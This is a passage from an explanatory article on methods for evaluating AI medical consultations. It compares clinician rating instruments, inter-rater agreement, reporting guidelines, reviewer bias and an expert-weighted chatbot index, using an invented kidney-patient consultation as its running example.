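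The remedy is a rule applied separately from the total score. For example, a consultation fails, regardless of its other scores, if the patient needed same-day care and the AI did not send them to it, or if the AI advised something likely to cause serious harm. Under this rule the polite AI fails and the brusque AI passes, and reviewers can still score both for courtesy. A developer would then see "one unsafe consultation in 100" next to the 4.987.

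An AI that sends everybody to hospital will never fail the first half of this rule, so the test needs patients who can safely stay at home and a separate count of needless referrals. The brusque AI also passes without finding out about the ibuprofen. If nobody at the hospital asks either, the man could go home, start taking it again and be back within weeks, so the checklist is still needed.

The rule also depends heavily on a yes/no judgment that clinicians often disagree about, as they did on emergency referrals in HealthBench. Writing the threshold down from a guideline beforehand should help, but reviewers will still have to use some judgment. If the man's kidney results had been normal, a reviewer applying the advice of Alfonzo and colleagues would have to decide whether a week of tiredness counts as "acutely unwell". A reviewer who thought it didn't could defend repeating the test the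 next day, but not the next month. It would be sensible to have two reviewers apply the rule separately and a third settle any disagreement.

### The instruments side by side

The next two tables compare the main forms. A dash means that the form has no separate item for the subject, or that the researchers reported no use or figure.

| Instrument | What reviewers judge | History | Tests | Medicines | Conclusion | Free text |
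|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACES-based scales (AMIE, TelePACES) | Consultation; for AMIE, also a questionnaire filled in afterwards | Five items | Within the plan | Medication history; drug choice within the plan | Diagnosis and plan; AMIE's form adds escalation | Comments in the video study of AMIE |
| AI co-clinician checklists | Video call | Questions named for the case | Where the case needs them | Where the case needs them | Diagnosis, treatment, triage and red flags | — |
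| Penda form | Clinician's record | Score and error boxes | Score and error boxes | Choice and dose | Diagnosis and treatment | — |
| Cedars-Sinai grade | Recommendations, read with the chat and call | — | Within the grade | Within the grade | One grade for everything | Reasons for differing grades |
| NOHARM | Advice on a written case | — | Every option rated | Every option rated | Referral and follow-up options | — |
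| g-AMIE note form | Note and message, read with the chat | Whether the note matches the chat | As recorded in the note | As recorded in the note | Assessment and plan sections | — |
| CREOLA | Note, read with the transcript | Facts omitted or invented | Facts omitted or invented | Facts omitted or invented | Facts omitted or invented | Reason for each label |
| Rwanda and Kenya form | One answer | — | — | — | Consensus, omissions and harm | — |
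| OMNI | Any output | Asking for missing information | — | — | Accuracy, safety and completeness | A box for each domain |
| HealthBench | One reply | Where a criterion covers it | Where a criterion covers it | Where a criterion covers it | Where a criterion covers it | — |

| Instrument | Scale | Reviewers per case | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACES-based scales | Mostly 1 to 5 | Three specialists for AMIE; one resident per call for TelePACES | Tau-b −0.063 to 0.862 for TelePACES |
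| AI co-clinician checklists | 0 to 2 | One resident per call | Tau-b 0.545 to 0.915 |
| Penda form | 1 to 5, plus error boxes | One physician, or two for a quarter of visits | Kappa 0.22 to 0.29 |
| Cedars-Sinai grade | Four grades | Two physicians, sometimes a third | Kappa 0.756, after discussion |
| NOHARM | 1 to 9 for each option | Three physicians | Within a three-point band for 95.5% of the clear options |
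| g-AMIE note form | 1 to 5 | — | — |
| CREOLA | Major or minor error | Two doctors and a senior clinician | — |
| Rwanda and Kenya form | 1 to 5 | Two doctors | Weighted kappa −0.10 to 0.55 in Kenya |
| OMNI | Four options | Three or four clinicians | AC2 0.49 to 0.80 |
| HealthBench | Yes or no, with points | A language model | Macro-F1 0.709 against physicians |

The polite AI's failure to ask about ibuprofen shows how the instruments in the first table differ. Anyone who sees only a record or a finished answer can't detect the omission. Reviewers using the g-AMIE note form do see the chat, but they are instructed not to mark the note down for a gap in the interview. Only a case-specific checklist or criterion would direct a reviewer to this question.

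The multimodal AMIE study's items on uploaded documents are the best general items for the misread potassium. On most other general forms, a reviewer has to count the mistake in a score for the diagnosis or plan.

Reviewers could easily miss the problem with ramipril. Most items on medicines cover whether the AI chose a suitable drug, and this AI chose none. The danger is that the man already takes ramipril and should stop, and few of the general items would prompt a reviewer to consider that. Test designers could fix this by adding one item, such as "identified any current medicine that the patient should stop or change".

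The agreement column can't be used to rank the forms because it mixes five different statistics and a percentage. Some were calculated before discussion and one after it. Some measure agreement on order, and others measure agreement on the score itself.

### Why scores from different studies cannot be pooled

On a percentage scale, the polite AI's average of 3.7 becomes 67.5%, so the same conversation scored 67.5%, 45% and 17.5% on three forms. The mean of these scores, 43%, has no meaningful interpretation. Anyone who pools published scores has the same problem, and usually cannot see the conversations.

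Yang and colleagues sorted the criteria in their 71 studies into six indicators: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. They had to go by each criterion's definition, because studies used the same name for different things. "Usefulness", for example, could mean relevance, completeness or clarity. Five studies gave no definitions.

In their review of 142 studies, Tam and colleagues reached a different list. It has 17 dimensions under five principles, whose initials give their framework its name, QUEST:

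| Principle | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Quality of information | Accuracy, relevance, currency, comprehensiveness, consistency, agreement, usefulness |
| Understanding and reasoning | Understanding, reasoning |
| Expression style and persona | Clarity, empathy |
| Safety and harm | Bias, harm, self-awareness, fabrication or plagiarism |
| Trust and confidence | Trust, satisfaction |

The two lists classify some errors differently. Yang and colleagues count a self-contradictory answer as a failure of consistency. Tam and colleagues count it as a failure of agreement, their term for coherence with established facts. Tam and colleagues also list "omission" as a concept related to accuracy, while Yang and colleagues would put missing information under completeness. If one study reports 90% accuracy and another reports 70%, the second may just have counted omissions as inaccuracies.

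Neither list has a heading for the questions an AI should have asked. Both reviews mostly cover studies in which a model answered a question or a written case, and their categories describe answers. For example, "Understanding" in QUEST means interpreting the user's query correctly, which the polite AI did well.

The studies in the review by Yang and colleagues also used different rating scales, with three, four, five, six, ten or twelve points. Twenty-three of the 71 studies relied on a rubric that the researchers had made themselves, and only two relied on a validated instrument alone. Scores from a home-made rubric can't be compared with those from other studies, because no other study will have used it. Such a rubric can still be good, and every case-specific checklist is home-made to some extent.

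Pooling the studies' results would be most misleading about safety. The review found that 56 of the 71 studies assessed accuracy but only 18 assessed any aspect of safety. Twelve considered whether an answer could cause harm, and one checked whether the model gave suitable warnings. An average across these studies would mostly reflect whether models state facts correctly and clearly, so a clear but unsafe answer could still score well.

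Comparisons within a study are much more reliable, because the same reviewers apply the same form to the same cases. To link studies, researchers could agree on a few dozen recorded consultations, some of them dangerous, and have every new panel score them along with its own cases. If one panel gave the shared recordings an average of 3.2 and another gave them 4.1, readers would know how far to trust a comparison between the panels' other scores.

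### What reporting guidelines ask for

Better reporting would at least show readers how two studies differ. Tam and colleagues looked at four guidelines for research on medical AI: CLAIM for imaging, STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy, CONSORT-AI for trials and MI-CLAIM for clinical models in general. None specifically covered how people should evaluate a language model's output.

CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, published in 2025, is closer to the subject because it is a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Researchers who follow it report the model and its version, their prompts, how they queried the chatbot, and how they defined and judged a good answer. Model details matter more here than in most medical research because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot between the experiment and its publication.

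A reader of a rubric study also needs to see the full form with its anchors and to know what each reviewer saw, how many reviewers scored each case, what training they had, and how they settled disagreements. The number of reviewers per case is easy to confuse with the size of the panel. The Penda study, for example, had a large panel, but most records had a single reviewer.

Yang and colleagues also recommend describing each score level with a sample answer and holding practice rounds before the real scoring. A study can follow any of these guidelines fully and still use a form on which a polite AI scores higher than a brusque one, but good reporting would let readers notice this.

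### How much depends on the reviewer

Most panels are small. Among the 68 studies in the review by Yang and colleagues that described their panel, 47 had five evaluators or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough idea of what extra reviewers add. If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer's score, the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

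If *r* is 0.25, about the level of agreement at Penda, the reliability of the average rating would be 0.50 with three reviewers per case, 0.63 with five and 0.75 with nine. The formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors, so it is too optimistic if they share a bias. Doctors who all like well-written explanations, for example, will agree closely about a polite AI because of that shared preference.

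Reviewers' strictness also matters if different people score different systems. Suppose a strict reviewer gives every consultation one point less than a lenient colleague would. If the strict reviewer scored the polite AI and the lenient one scored the brusque AI, the polite AI would get 2.7 on the general scale and the brusque AI 3.1. The better AI would score higher, but only because its reviewer was lenient. Researchers can avoid this by having each reviewer score both systems. In the HealthBench data, differences between physicians explained very little of the variation, but those were yes/no judgments. Personal standards probably affect scores more on a five-point scale with descriptions only at its ends.

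A reviewer's specialty affects what they notice. A pharmacist would probably ask about the ibuprofen at once, and a kidney specialist would object to the ramipril. Yet 51 of the 71 studies used clinicians from a single specialty. Yang and colleagues also found clinicians judging how comprehensible or empathetic an answer would be for patients, and think this mismatch may make the ratings less consistent and less valid. Patients are better placed to judge those items, though they are poorly placed to judge clinical details such as the potassium.

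Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers rate AI output lower because it comes from AI. In a study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Gaube, Suresh, Raue and colleagues showed physicians advice written by human experts, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not.

A more recent randomised study with internal medicine faculty found no such penalty. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report on Bioengineer.org, the physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they thought it came from. Doctors may have grown used to AI since the earlier experiment, or radiologists may be more protective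 of a task that is wholly theirs. Because the two studies differ in both specialty and task, comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

Belief about the source appears to have a much larger effect in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, in which licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice without knowing who had written it. They could not tell AI advice from expert advice, but the odds of a better rating were much lower when they believed the advice came from AI (odds ratios of 0.03 to 0.15), and about 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. This is weaker evidence of prejudice than it seems, because the study did not assign the beliefs. A psychologist who thought an answer was excellent may have concluded for that reason that an expert had written it.

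Experiments that assign the label avoid this problem, so they are the better guide, and the newer one is reassuring about internal medicine. Blinding is still worth keeping, because a small bias in either direction could decide a close comparison like the one between AMIE's plans and the clinicians' in Boston, where evaluators often guessed the source correctly. Asking reviewers to guess, as that study did, takes almost no effort and is best done after they have submitted their scores. Any link between guesses and scores needs the same caution as the psychologists' results.

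Blinding also doesn't help when reviewers would accept an error from any source. Gaube and colleagues found that physicians made significantly worse diagnoses after receiving inaccurate advice, regardless of its supposed source. The AI's confident "slightly high" could similarly influence a reviewer who reads it before the potassium result. Reviewers could instead see the test results first and write down what they would do.

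### Letting experts set the weights

The weights in the invented consultation were arbitrary. In 2026, researchers from Capital Medical University in Beijing and ByteDance, the company behind the Chinese app Douyin, published a more systematic approach. To build an index for rating health chatbots as products, they had experts decide which items to include and how much each should count.

Work on the index began with a Delphi process, in which experts rate a list separately and then rate a revised version. Sixteen experts took part in the first round and 15 in the second. They rated each item on how important it was, how easy it was to measure, and how much it would affect the result. The final index has 28 detailed items in three groups: health consultation, user experience, and ethics and compliance.

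The weights come from the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare items two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (one is extremely more important). If an expert judges one of two items three times as important as the other, the items get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The experts weight the groups this way, then the subgroups, then the items, and an item's final weight is its own share multiplied by those of its subgroup and group. For example, the item on complete collection of the user's information gets 0.165 of its subgroup's weight, the subgroup gets 0.309 of the health consultation group's weight, and that group gets 0.411 of the total. The item's final weight is 0.165 × 0.309 × 0.411, or 2.1%.

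| Group or item | Weight |
|---|---|
| **Ethics and compliance** | **47.8%** |
| Factually incorrect information | 8.89% |
| Hallucination | 6.97% |
| Emergency response | 6.05% |
| Has an ethics committee | 2.05% |
| Has privacy terms | 1.85% |
| Displays a disclaimer | 1.61% |
| **Health consultation** | **41.1%** |
| Accurate treatment recommendations | 12.16% |
| Comprehensive treatment recommendations | 5.62% |
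| Accurate reasoning about disease | 3.89% |
| Complete collection of information | 2.10% |
| **User experience** | **11.1%** |

Some of the weighting is sensible. Treatment accuracy has the largest weight of any item, more than the whole of user experience, so an AI couldn't raise its score much by being polite.

Other weights are hard to defend for judging consultations. Collecting complete information from the patient counts for about as much as the company having an ethics committee. Together, the committee, the privacy terms and the disclaimer count for 5.5%, more than twice as much as collecting that information. These three items will be the same in every consultation and cannot help the man with high potassium, though a regulator deciding whether to license an app might reasonably care about them.

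Suppose the polite AI scored zero on all six items that its mistakes plausibly affect: collection of information, disease reasoning, both treatment items, factual errors and emergency response. It would lose 38.7% of the points, but full marks on everything else would still give it 61%. Expert weights make the trade-offs explicit, but good marks can still offset a dangerous mistake when an index adds up weighted scores.

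The weights also depend on the tree structure. Collection of information shares its subgroup with four other items, emergency response with only two. Splitting an item in two, or moving it to a branch with fewer items, could change its weight even if nobody's opinion of it changed.

The experts' own ratings don't show such large differences either. In the second round they gave the three groups average importance scores of 4.93, 4.87 and 4.67 out of 5, in the order of the table. Yet ethics and compliance ended up with more than four times the weight of user experience. The pairwise method forces distinctions that a rating scale doesn't, which can be useful but can also exaggerate slight preferences. Software automatically adjusted inconsistent comparisons, so some of the final weights may reflect its corrections as well as the experts' views.

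The researchers describe the experts' agreement as high because Kendall's *W* was statistically significant, but in the second round *W* was only 0.13 to 0.17, on a scale from 0 (no agreement on the ranking) to 1 (identical rankings). With 15 experts, a *W* of 0.13 corresponds to an average rank correlation between two experts of (15 × 0.13 − 1) / 14, or about 0.07. The significance test shows only that the rankings were not completely unrelated. But nearly every item averaged well above 4 out of 5, so there were only small differences to rank.

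The make-up of the panel may explain the emphasis on compliance. Seven of the 15 experts worked in health management and policy, two in hospital management and two in health law. Only four of the 15 were based at a medical institution. After the first round, the research team cut an item on assessing the risks of treatment because they judged that it overlapped with reasoning about health problems, although the experts had rated its importance 4.94 out of 5. A panel with more pharmacists and emergency doctors might well have objected to that cut.

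The researchers had not yet tried the index on real chatbots. A simple first test would be to score consultations that clinicians have already sorted into safe and unsafe, and see whether the expert weights separate the two groups better than equal weights do.
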